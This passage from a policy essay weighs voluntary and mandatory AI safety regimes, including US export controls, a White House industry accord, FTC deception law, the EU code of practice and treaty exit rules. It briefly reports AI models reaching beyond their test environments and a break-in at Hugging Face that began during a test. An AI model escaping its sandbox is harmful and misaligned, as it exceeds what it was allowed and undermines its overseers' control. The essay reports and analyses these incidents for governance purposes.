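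The Center also calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order. This fairly describes the policy, since the administration had promised not to require approval and was soon granting it. But it overstates the legal conflict, because the order left the Commerce Department's existing powers unchanged.

### When a threat makes people join

A scheme is voluntary only in name if refusing to join would put a developer at a disadvantage it could not reasonably bear. This can happen when members receive an enormous benefit, or when officials threaten to use some other power against companies that stay out.

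A threat gets developers to join only if joining protects them from it. Suppose a 30-day review would cost a developer, Larkfield, $40 million in delayed sales. If Larkfield refuses, it believes there is a 10% chance that the government will shut down its model after launch, which would cost $600 million, so its expected loss from refusing is $60 million. If the review removed that risk, Larkfield would save $20 million by joining. If the review only halved the risk, it would reduce the expected loss by $30 million, which is less than the review costs, and Larkfield would do better to refuse.

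Anthropic's experience before the ban looks more like the second case. It had tested its safeguards with the government and lost access to its models anyway. But the 30-day scheme didn't exist yet, so the government hadn't broken any promise about what joining would bring. If the government wants companies to join because of the threat, it needs to assure them that passing the review means they won't be banned over the same weakness soon after.

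With threats of this kind, the government could demand much more than an ordinary opt-in licensor could. Larkfield can leave the testing scheme at any time, but it can't escape the export-control laws without moving abroad, which the government could probably stop. The government's demands needn't have anything to do with safety, however. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told The Register that a government role in choosing early users could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

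The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which a government lets the Republican National Committee try a new model before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A published rule for choosing partners would make this kind of abuse easier to spot, but Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing them.

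The administration finished its testing framework by the deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported two days later that the White House wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center's article.)

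There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the length of a review, the grounds for objecting to a model or the appeals process. Without knowing those rules, a small developer can't estimate the cost of joining, and the public can't tell whether the government is being too strict or too lax. Large developers can at least ask, since the White House invited industry partners to a meeting about the framework after finishing it, according to WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

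Anthropic responded by asking for a law. In its statement on the ban, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would place more duties on developers than the June order, but would make those duties clear.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord of 29 September again relied on promises. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made the 2023 commitments, weren't among the six, though their absence doesn't show that they refused.

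The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the accord's four promises. Each company will have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and that stop the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team will make sure the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent committee of the company's board will receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

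This is more focused than the 2023 list. It drops the promises about climate change and public education, and whether a company has an outside auditor is a yes-or-no question. The promise about hacking also responds to real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments.

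But the accord has no licensor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. If Larkfield signed and its auditor was strict, Larkfield could hire another one the next year. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the four promises requires the company to show them to the government or the public. Outsiders might never know if the auditor found that Larkfield's controls didn't work and the board ignored the finding.

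In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article about a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI audits and would probably gain from rules that kept less qualified firms out of the market, but the question is still a good one. California will have an answer once its agency starts vetting auditors, and the six companies could agree to use only auditors that pass its vetting.

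For two months the accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the six companies met and agreed on some deadlines, which The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Date | Step | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The companies "agreed" |
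| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The companies "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | The companies "will aim to" |

The dates are an improvement because journalists can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. But they don't set a minimum quality for the auditor or the standards, so each company could meet all four deadlines and still have controls that miss the next break-in.

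The accord does not say how a company can withdraw, and a company that abandoned it would lose little more than if it broke any other bare pledge, though it might annoy the president. Trump called the accord morally binding, but the June episode gives companies a more practical reason to stay, because an administration that has used export controls against a developer once could do so again. That pressure depends on whether the president cares if companies keep these promises. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

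### Could the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken promise?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main American consumer protection agency. The law that created it forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long treated a broken public promise as a possible deception. It generally has to show that a company said something likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that the statement mattered to their decisions. This applies even if the company made the promise voluntarily.

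A voluntary promise can therefore have some legal force, but how much depends on what Larkfield does after signing the accord:

| What Larkfield does | How strong a deception case would be |
|---|---|
| Tells customers an outside auditor checks its models, but never hires one | Strong |
| Quietly drops its auditor and leaves the old claim on its website | Strong |
| Hires a cheap auditor who finds nothing | Weak, unless Larkfield exaggerated what the auditor did |
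| Announces that it is leaving the accord and dismisses its auditor | Very weak |
| Misses a meeting that it said it would "aim" to hold | Very weak |

Deception law can stop a company from leaving a voluntary scheme in secret, but it does little to stop one from leaving openly. In 2023 a company could drop a commitment without anybody noticing. A serious threat of FTC action would give it a reason to announce the change, and customers and legislators could then react.

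The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer worried about the FTC will replace "we will hire an auditor" with "we will aim to work with auditors". The wording of the December deadlines shows how much this could matter.

The FTC normally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can get an order that forbids the company from repeating the deception, and the company can then face large fines if it breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, without a fine, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. Seven years is a very long time given how fast AI develops. State attorneys general can also bring deception cases under their own consumer laws, some of which allow fines without a prior order.

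The FTC would also have to be willing to act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. His role could help the FTC learn about a broken promise. But he may be reluctant to sue a company whose cooperation he needs, because the force is also meant to keep America ahead in AI and, according to Crowell & Moring, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

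### The EU's code of practice

Unlike the American schemes, the European one is backed by a law. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply whether or not a developer has joined the scheme.

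The Act states many of these duties in general terms. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that explains how to meet them. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third is relevant only to developers of the most powerful models.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

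Letting developers sign one chapter at a time probably helped. xAI objected to the copyright rules and might not have signed the safety chapter if the Commission had required all three. The drawback is that developers can skip the chapters they find most burdensome, though they still have to meet the legal duties those chapters explain.

A signatory gains a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission can check whether the developer is following the code instead of assessing the developer's own methods from scratch. The Commission promised to be patient during the first year with signatories still implementing the code, and it can take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. This is much less protection than Ball's safe harbour, because signing doesn't prove compliance or stop an injured person from suing.

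The AI Office, part of the Commission, does the checking. The Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield had worldwide annual sales of $30 billion, the fine could reach $900 million.

### Why leaving the code changes so little

A developer that leaves the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Suppose the duties in the Act cost Larkfield $90 million a year, and the code's more detailed requirements add $10 million. If it left the code, Larkfield would save the $10 million but spend $25 million a year on lawyers and experts to defend its own methods.

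| | Signs the code | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Duties in the Act | $90 million | $90 million |
| Extra duties in the code | $10 million | $0 |
| Proving compliance by other means | $0 | $25 million |
| Total | $100 million | $115 million |

Larkfield signs because it saves $15 million a year. If the Commission added $20 million of new duties to the code, signing would cost $120 million and Larkfield would leave. The public would lose $30 million worth of safety work but keep the other $90 million. If all the same duties had been in a purely optional licence, Larkfield could have dropped all $120 million worth.

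A developer that leaves the code therefore escapes only the requirements that go beyond the Act, though these can still matter. The Act requires a developer to report a serious incident "without undue delay", while the code sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. If Larkfield left, it would still have to report a break-in, but it could argue about how much delay was undue. It might also try to do without the outside evaluators that the code often calls for, by claiming that its own staff had tested the model well enough to satisfy the Act.

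The calculation also assumes that the AI Office examines outsiders as carefully as signatories. That will be hard, because a developer that uses its own methods takes more work to check. If the Office is short of engineers and accepts whatever outsiders send it, Larkfield might spend only $5 million on proving compliance and quietly cut its safety work from $90 million to $60 million. Staying out would then cost it $65 million instead of $115 million. Signatories would notice that Larkfield was doing less without being penalized, and some would leave the code. To keep companies in the code, the Office should inspect those outside it first.

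Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice but has the same legal duties as its rivals, so its record will show whether those duties have much effect without the code. They were hard to enforce in the first year because the AI Act didn't let the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Until then, a company outside the code risked little more than difficult correspondence with the Commission.

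## Designing an opt-in regime among several countries

The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act, but nobody has that power over governments. Each country decides whether to join an international agreement on safety duties for AI developers, and most treaties let members leave.

A regime among several countries also lets a developer such as Larkfield get its licence in the member country with the lightest duties and sell its models in all the others. The designer therefore has to keep governments in the regime and stop companies from choosing the most lenient member.

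### Why a treaty may stop at four members

The economist Scott Barrett developed a theory of treaties that have to enforce themselves. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such treaties. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) gives a version of the theory simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose ten identical states can each pass a strict safety law for their developers. Each law imposes a burden of 1 unit on the state that passes it but makes the whole world safer, which is worth 0.3 units to each of the ten. A state acting alone would lose 1 unit to gain 0.3, so it does nothing. If all ten act, each gains 3 units and loses 1, for a net gain of 2.

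In Barrett's model, states first decide whether to join the treaty. The members then decide together whether to act, while outsiders decide separately and never act. Members act only if this leaves them better off than if they all did nothing. If three members acted, each would gain 0.9 and lose 1, so they don't act, but four would each gain 1.2 and lose 1, so they do.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
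|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (nobody acts) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | nobody is outside | 2.7 |

VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* lists three conditions for a stable agreement: no member wants to leave, no outsider wants to join, and members do better than they would without an agreement. Only a group of four meets all three here. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop acting, and the one that left loses its 0.2. A fifth member gets 0.5 but would get 1.2 by leaving, because the other four would carry on without it.

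Each of the six outsiders gets six times as much as each member doing the work. Barrett notes that if states chose one after another, the first six would refuse and the last four would have to join. Governments therefore have a reason to refuse early and publicly.

The number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of acting divided by the benefit to each state. This leads to Barrett's most pessimistic result.

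| Benefit of one state's law to each state | Stable members | Total gain achieved | Total gain if all ten acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

All ten states cooperate when there is little to gain, but when there is a lot to gain, two members are enough to make acting worthwhile, so the other eight can rely on those two to do the work.

With five or more members, a state that leaves saves its cost of 1 and loses only the 0.3 it got from its own law. It gains 0.7, so keeping all ten in requires a penalty of at least 0.7 on outsiders. Members could threaten to repeal their own laws if any state left, which would leave that state 2 worse off than if it had stayed. But to punish it, the other nine would each have to give up the 1.7 they were still getting from their laws, so they would probably renegotiate instead. Barrett counts a punishment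 as credible only if the states responsible for it would want to carry it out.

### How AI differs from the example

Most of the leading developers are American, so a group of four countries without the United States might cover very little frontier AI. But a state with enough to lose may act alone. Barrett thinks this willingness helped the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, because the benefits of a ban were so large that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. If the American government became equally worried about AI, it would regulate without a treaty.

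The model also assumes that nobody can exclude outsiders from the benefits. This is true of a lower risk of an engineered pandemic, but members can reserve advanced chips, access to models and warnings about new attacks for one another. This helps the designer because members can use these benefits as rewards.

Rivalry makes cooperation harder. Barrett assumes that each state's law helps other members at least as much as it helps outsiders, but outsiders might also win business from members whose developers have slowed down. If each law were worth 0.4 to an outsider and 0.3 to a member, a state that left a group of ten would get 3.6 instead of 2.0. The penalty needed to keep it in the group would rise from 0.7 to 1.6.

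Abiri argues that such an advantage wouldn't last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He may be right, but governments act on what they expect, and he also describes how fear of losing the race leads them to remove safeguards.

For some dangers, the benefit comes only when every state takes part, rather than growing steadily with each new member. Suppose a single unregulated developer could cause a disaster, so that the laws are worth 3 to each state if all ten act and nothing otherwise. A state that left would see its net benefit fall from 2 to 0, so all ten would stay without any penalty. But each state needs to be confident that the other nine are enforcing their laws, or it will lose 1 by enforcing its own. For such dangers, money is better spent on inspections than on penalties.

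Barrett found that treaties stay small even if every member keeps its promises. The theory may be too optimistic about compliance with an AI treaty, because a government might sign it and secretly exempt its favourite developer.

### How many members to wait for

States can write a treaty so that its duties take effect only after a minimum number of them have joined, so no state risks being the only one with a strict law. In the example, the right number is four.

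The duties also have to lapse if membership falls below four. If the treaty still bound the remaining three members, a state would get 0.9 by leaving and only 0.2 by staying, so the group would no longer be stable. This rule is uncomfortable because one departure would end the protection in all four countries. The treaty could soften it by keeping the duties in force for models that developers have already trained.

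A minimum of ten members would give each of the ten states a veto, and nobody would take that minimum seriously, since nine states could do well without the tenth. Barrett points out that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum, which suggests that the minimum mainly helps states start together.

Having the treaty take effect once a set number of countries join makes little sense for AI, because ten countries without a frontier developer could meet that condition. The treaty could instead take effect once its members together host, say, 70% of the computing used to train frontier models. The United States would probably have a veto under such a rule, but a regime without the United States would achieve little anyway. A threshold so high that China also had a veto would be harder to justify if the other members could make real progress without China.

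The first members also have to decide how strict to be. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) cites work by Downs and colleagues arguing that a few committed states can reach a deeper agreement and admit others later. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds that the group can be large and grow over time if its members cooperate only partially. For AI, a strict start seems better if the first members are home to most frontier developers. If they aren't, a lighter standard that brings in the missing countries may protect more people.

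### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate treaty that would penalise countries for staying out. "Think of the treaty as a club," he said in a lecture reported in IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014). Members would agree to a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members.

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) modelled international climate agreements and found that without penalties, the only stable groups cut emissions very little. Small trade penalties could hold a large group together, but according to *A Climate Club Approach to International Agreements* (2015), a relatively low tariff brought high participation only when the target carbon price was no more than $50 a ton.

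A stricter AI standard would likewise need a heavier penalty. If a law costs 2 and is worth 0.6 to each state, a state gains 1.4 by leaving, twice as much as before.

The size of the club also matters, because an outsider pays the tariff only on sales to members. Suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.08.

| Members | Penalty on each outsider | Does an outsider want to join? |
|---|---|---|
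| 9 | 0.72 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.64 | No |
| 4 | 0.32 | No |

This tariff keeps all ten states in the club once they have joined. But if two stay out, neither has a reason to join, and the others will leave until only four are left. To grow from four members, the club would need a tariff that cost each outsider 0.175 per member, more than twice as much as this one. A club should therefore start with large economies, whose tariffs cost outsiders the most, or with a high tariff that it lowers as it grows.

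Members are more likely to impose a threatened tariff on all goods from non-members than to repeal their own safety laws, because they would keep the benefit of those laws and collect some revenue. But their own consumers would pay higher prices, and non-members might retaliate. The tariff would also conflict with the limits that most countries have accepted in the World Trade Organization.

Nordhaus's results come from a model, but the Montreal Protocol actually restricted trade between members and non-members. Barrett credits these restrictions with deterring countries from staying out and helping to enforce the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such penalty. The Montreal Protocol addressed an easier problem than AI, because its benefits were so large and customs officers can identify a refrigerant more easily than the model behind a piece of software.

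### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed using trade penalties to enforce AI safety standards. An International AI Organization would set the minimum standards and certify countries that met them. To qualify, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. Larkfield would deal only with its own country's regulator.

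Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. The United States already does something similar in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet International Civil Aviation Organization standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't.

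A member might prefer to keep trading with an outsider and let others bear the cost of a ban. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that ignored the ban could lose its own certificate and face the same ban. Enforcement normally depends on members acting together, but under this rule they would have to coordinate to avoid it.

Certifying countries also protects commercial secrets. International inspectors wouldn't need to see Larkfield's models, because the national regulator would examine the company and the organisation would examine the regulator. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly. Trager and colleagues would start the regime with a small group if necessary, and in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest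 that even a few major players could start it.

Certifying countries is hard to combine with national opt-in licences. If the United States were certified but Larkfield had declined the American licence, Larkfield could sell to every member country without meeting the standard. To prevent this, the certified country would have to make the minimum duties compulsory, or other members would have to check each company's licence as well.

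Tracing AI through a supply chain would be very difficult. Suppose a carmaker in a certified country imports brakes, and the engineer who wrote their software had help from an uncertified model. A customs officer would have no way to know. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. Members could start with a narrower ban on selling access to uncertified models, though people could still download models whose developers publish the weights.

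The penalty is also weakest against the most important countries. If the United States lost its certificate, the other members would have to give up most of the best models or quietly agree not to enforce the ban. A commission would face the same problem if it tried to close a licensor that oversees four of the five developers. Milder penalties would be more credible. For example, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and which the proposal is partly based on, puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

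Trager and colleagues leave out military and intelligence systems because they expect arms control to be slower and more difficult. That is realistic, but it leaves a large gap, because a country could keep its certificate while a developer trained a dangerous model under a defence contract. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the laws it covers, and that governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents.

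A monitoring organisation could help countries steal technology. Many people believe that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency in this way. If each country inspects its own companies, the danger is smaller, but other members will find it harder to discover that a regulator is protecting those companies.

### How shipowners choose a country

Shipping is an industry where companies can already choose which government regulates them. The country where an owner registers a ship, called the flag state, has the main responsibility for its safety. Many owners register in countries they have little connection with, to get lower taxes, cheaper crews or lighter rules. Critics call these registrations flags of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest registries.

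A shipowner can change a ship's flag without moving offices or customers, so reflagging costs far less than relocating. The country that registers the ship earns the fees, while other countries suffer most of the damage when something goes wrong. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American company's tanker flying the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled its oil onto the French coast.

European governments couldn't make Liberia regulate its ships more strictly, but they could inspect ships that entered their own ports. In 1982, 14 of them signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control. Their inspectors board foreign ships, check them against international standards and detain unsafe ones. They apply these standards even if the flag state hasn't accepted the relevant treaty, so an owner gains nothing in port by registering a ship in a country that stayed out of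 it.

The ports also publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often they detain each flag's ships, and they inspect ships with poorly rated flags more often. This gives owners a reason to choose a well-rated flag and registries a reason to turn away ships likely to be detained. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have both earned places on the white list.

A country where Larkfield sells its models could act like a port, inspecting models with lenient licences more often than those with strict ones. Suppose Larkfield releases three models a year, a lenient country's licence would save it $15 million a year, and each inspection costs it $10 million in delay. If the countries where it sells inspect every model with a lenient licence but only one in three with a strict licence, the lenient licence costs Larkfield an extra $20 million a year in inspections. That is more than the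 licence saves, so Larkfield would choose the strict one.

However, port inspection, like any rule that applies only to sales, misses poor security at the developer's laboratory and tests of unreleased models, such as the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. A downloadable model can also reach users without being inspected. Countries still have to rely on the developer's home government to control these dangers, which is the best argument for certifying that government.

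### Accepting one another's tests

Suppose five countries each require the same $20 million test. Larkfield would pay $100 million to be tested in all five, but only $20 million if the other four accepted the first country's results, an arrangement called mutual recognition. The $80 million saving would make Larkfield much keener to join, and it wouldn't require anyone injured by AI to give up a legal claim.

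It would be risky for the countries to recognise each other's licences outright. If one of the five granted a licence after a superficial $5 million test, Larkfield would save $15 million by going there, and the other four would have no test worth relying on. It is safer to share the test results and let each country decide from them whether the model is safe enough. A government that worries more about biological weapons could then ask for one extra test without repeating the others.

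Joint testing by governments has a small precedent in AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, cites a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model by the American and British government institutes. Two institutes that test together can also learn whether they apply the same standard, which a country can't tell from a finished report.

China accepts the licences of foreign flight crews only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. An AI agreement could set a similar condition for recognising other countries' tests by specifying how much time and access the testers must have.

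Each member also needs a way to stop trusting another without leaving the regime. When a Russian airliner crashed in 2015 shortly after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt, Britain stopped flights to and from that airport without having to leave ICAO or wait for other members to agree. If a country's institute approved a dangerous model, other members should likewise be able to reject that institute's tests immediately and explain why afterwards.

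### Leaving a treaty

Helfer counted 1,547 cases between 1945 and 2004 of a state leaving a multilateral treaty registered with the United Nations. He argues that the right to leave can strengthen an agreement because it works as insurance, so states may accept deeper commitments if they can leave. Calder reasoned the same way when it was willing to sign a licence with free exit but not a permanent one. But members that expect others to leave will invest less in the treaty, and a state can use the threat of leaving to demand concessions.

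The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how weak an exit clause can be. A state may leave with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must tell the other members and the UN Security Council what those events are, but it judges for itself whether they are serious enough. Helfer notes that most arms-control treaties leave this decision to the departing state.

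North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it had to wait only one more day. Other members disagreed about whether this was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

An AI treaty should make a state that suspends its notice start the notice period again. Three months is also too short to cover the 150 days of training and testing in the earlier example. The Geneva Conventions have a better rule, which requires a year's notice and, if the departing state is at war, delays its exit until there is peace. An AI treaty could similarly delay an exit until developers in that country have finished and tested the models they are already training.

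North Korea could have ignored even a better withdrawal clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of a licensing regime therefore need penalties that begin automatically when a state leaves, and some control over what it takes with it. Otherwise, a state could join to buy advanced chips, fill its data centres and then withdraw. Chip exporters could make every sale conditional on inspections that continue after the state leaves. If it refused them, exporters could at least stop selling it replacement chips.

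Helfer sorts exit clauses into six types, and five of them would be worth considering or avoiding in an AI treaty.

| Exit clause | Likely effect in an AI treaty |
|---|---|
| A state may leave at any time | Attracts cautious states, but makes every promise less reliable |
| Nobody may leave for a fixed number of years | Gives members time to build regulators, but deters states unsure of the cost |
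| States may leave only at fixed intervals | Encourages members to review the standard together, but may lead to several exits at once |
| Joining a later treaty ends membership of the old one | Helps members replace an outdated standard |
| The treaty doesn't mention leaving | Looks permanent, but may not hold |

Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization, although neither organisation's founding treaty had an exit clause. All of them returned within a few years, and the organisations treated them as members that had been temporarily absent. An AI treaty should make returning just as easy once a state has accepted a new inspection.

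A state that leaves may also lose cooperation outside the treaty. Schmidt, a political scientist who studied treaties registered with the United Nations, argues that leaving damages a state's relations with the other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with it. That is a serious loss for a small country that depends on many treaties. The United States can withstand it more easily, and it has used exit to bargain before. It left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press them to change, and rejoined afterwards.

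Members can also leave together to make an agreement stricter. In the 1990s, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from an older trade agreement and joined the World Trade Organization, which replaced it. Developing countries then had to accept the whole new package or lose the benefits of the old agreement. The main AI powers could do the same to replace a weak safety standard that some members refused to amend. But they could also use this method to impose a weaker standard, or one that mainly protected their own companies.

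## Deciding what must stay mandatory because exit would defeat it

When a government leaves a treaty or a developer gives up its licence, the public loses the safety work that party was doing. The loss is often modest, but some duties do little good unless every frontier developer performs them, so those duties should stay mandatory.

### How one exit changes the total risk

Suppose each of the five developers has a 0.2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe if it holds the licence and a 1% chance if it doesn't. These numbers are invented, because nobody can measure the real ones. The calculation also assumes that the five risks are independent, so an accident at Westmoor wouldn't change the estimated chance of one at Larkfield.

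With all five developers in the licensing scheme, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is 0.998⁵, or about 99.0%, so the total risk is about 1.0% a year. If one developer leaves, its factor falls to 0.99 and the total risk rises to about 1.8%.

| Developers without a licence | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2.6% |
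| 3 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 4.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% |

After the first exit, the licensor still supervises four of the five developers. The one that left has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is more than the combined chance of about 0.8% for the other four.

The licensor might keep the fifth developer by loosening the standard for everyone. This is better than losing the developer only if each member's risk stays below about 0.36%, a fifth of the 1.8% total if the developer leaves. If dropping the six-week outside test raised each member's risk to 0.3%, the total would be 1.5%, and the concession would be worth making. At 0.5% each, the total would be 2.5%, and the licensor should keep the test and let the developer leave.

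The answer also depends on who is leaving.

| Leaver's yearly risk without a licence | Total risk after it leaves | Loosening is better while each member's risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.22% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.36% |
| 3% | 3.8% | 0.77% |

By this reasoning, the licensor should concede most to the developer that would be most dangerous outside the licensing scheme. But if developers knew the licensor did this, they would all have a reason to seem dangerous.

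A mandatory floor gets the licensor out of this position. If the law required every developer to perform the most important duties, and this cut an unlicensed developer's risk from 1% to 0.4%, one exit would raise the total only to 1.2%. Even if all five left, the total would be 2.0%, not much worse than a single exit without the floor. The licensor could then refuse most demands for a looser standard, because loosening it would be better than losing one member only if each member's risk stayed below 0.24%.

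Real risks are unlikely to be independent. If the other four developers cut corners to keep up with the one that left, and their risk rose to 0.3% each, a single exit would bring the total to 2.2% instead of 1.8%, even if none of them left too. If all five relied on the same flawed test, their failures would tend to happen together. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be lower than the table shows, but several might happen at once.

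### What makes an exit dangerous

Exit matters most for duties that protect people outside the company. Imagine that better security for Larkfield's model weights would cost $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. A theft would cost Larkfield $500 million and everyone else $10 billion. Larkfield won't pay for the extra security voluntarily, because it is worth only $5 million a year to the company, even though it is worth another $100 million a year to everyone else. If only an optional licence requires the security, the public loses this protection as soon as Larkfield decides the licence isn't worth having.

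Exit does more harm if the least careful developers leave first, as they tend to when a duty is strict and well checked. The licensor may then have excellent records on the four developers it worries about least and none on Westmoor.

Developers can also choose when to leave. Larkfield might train ten models over several years, with nine-tenths of the danger coming from one that is unusually good at designing viruses. If it held the licence for the other nine and left for that one, it would look like a loyal member even though the licence covered only a tenth of the danger. It would also have the strongest reason to leave then, because its most capable model might be both the most valuable and the most likely to fail a safety test. Tail obligations cover a model that is already in training, but not the next model of a developer that expects it to cause trouble and resigns before training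 starts.

Some dangers arise before a model has any customers, so a developer can withdraw from every market and still put people at risk. Legislation can fail to cover these dangers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began during such a test, so the bill might not have covered it.

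### When a developer can leave without much harm

Some duties mainly protect customers who can look after themselves. If the licence requires clear instructions for using a model in a hospital, and Larkfield leaves the scheme, the hospital can ask for the same instructions in its contract. Other duties protect the developer itself. If a theft would cost Larkfield $3 billion instead of $500 million, the extra security is worth $30 million a year to it, so it will keep paying the $20 million with or without a licence.

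Exit also does little harm if ordinary law already requires most of the same work, as the AI Act does for developers outside the EU's code of practice. It also does little harm if the duty is an experiment. If a developer leaves rather than run a new test that may find nothing, the licensor can learn something from that choice, and the public may not lose much.

A developer whose models are two years behind the leaders probably adds little risk by leaving the licensing scheme, because anyone who wanted to misuse a model could find a better one elsewhere. But it may catch up, so the mandatory floor should apply to any developer that builds a sufficiently capable model.

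### Sorting the duties

A single duty can have a part that everyone must perform and a part that the licence can leave optional.

| Duty | What happens if it is entirely optional | Mandatory for everyone | Optional, under the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | The developer with the most to hide stops reporting | Quick, confidential reports of serious incidents, including internal ones | Sharing near misses with other members |
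| Security | Developers spend too little because strangers bear most of the harm | Minimum protection for the weights of the most capable models | Stronger protection and joint exercises |
| Dangerous-capability tests | A developer leaves before training the model most likely to fail | Tests for a few catastrophic abilities, before wide internal use as well as before release | New tests and longer access for outsiders |
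| Power to halt a release | A developer hands back its licence and releases the model anyway | A government order that binds every developer | Milder penalties, such as suspending the safe harbour |

Incident reporting is the easiest of these to make compulsory. A report takes little effort to file, and other developers can use it to fix the same weakness. If reporting were voluntary, the government would learn most about the companies that cause the fewest problems.

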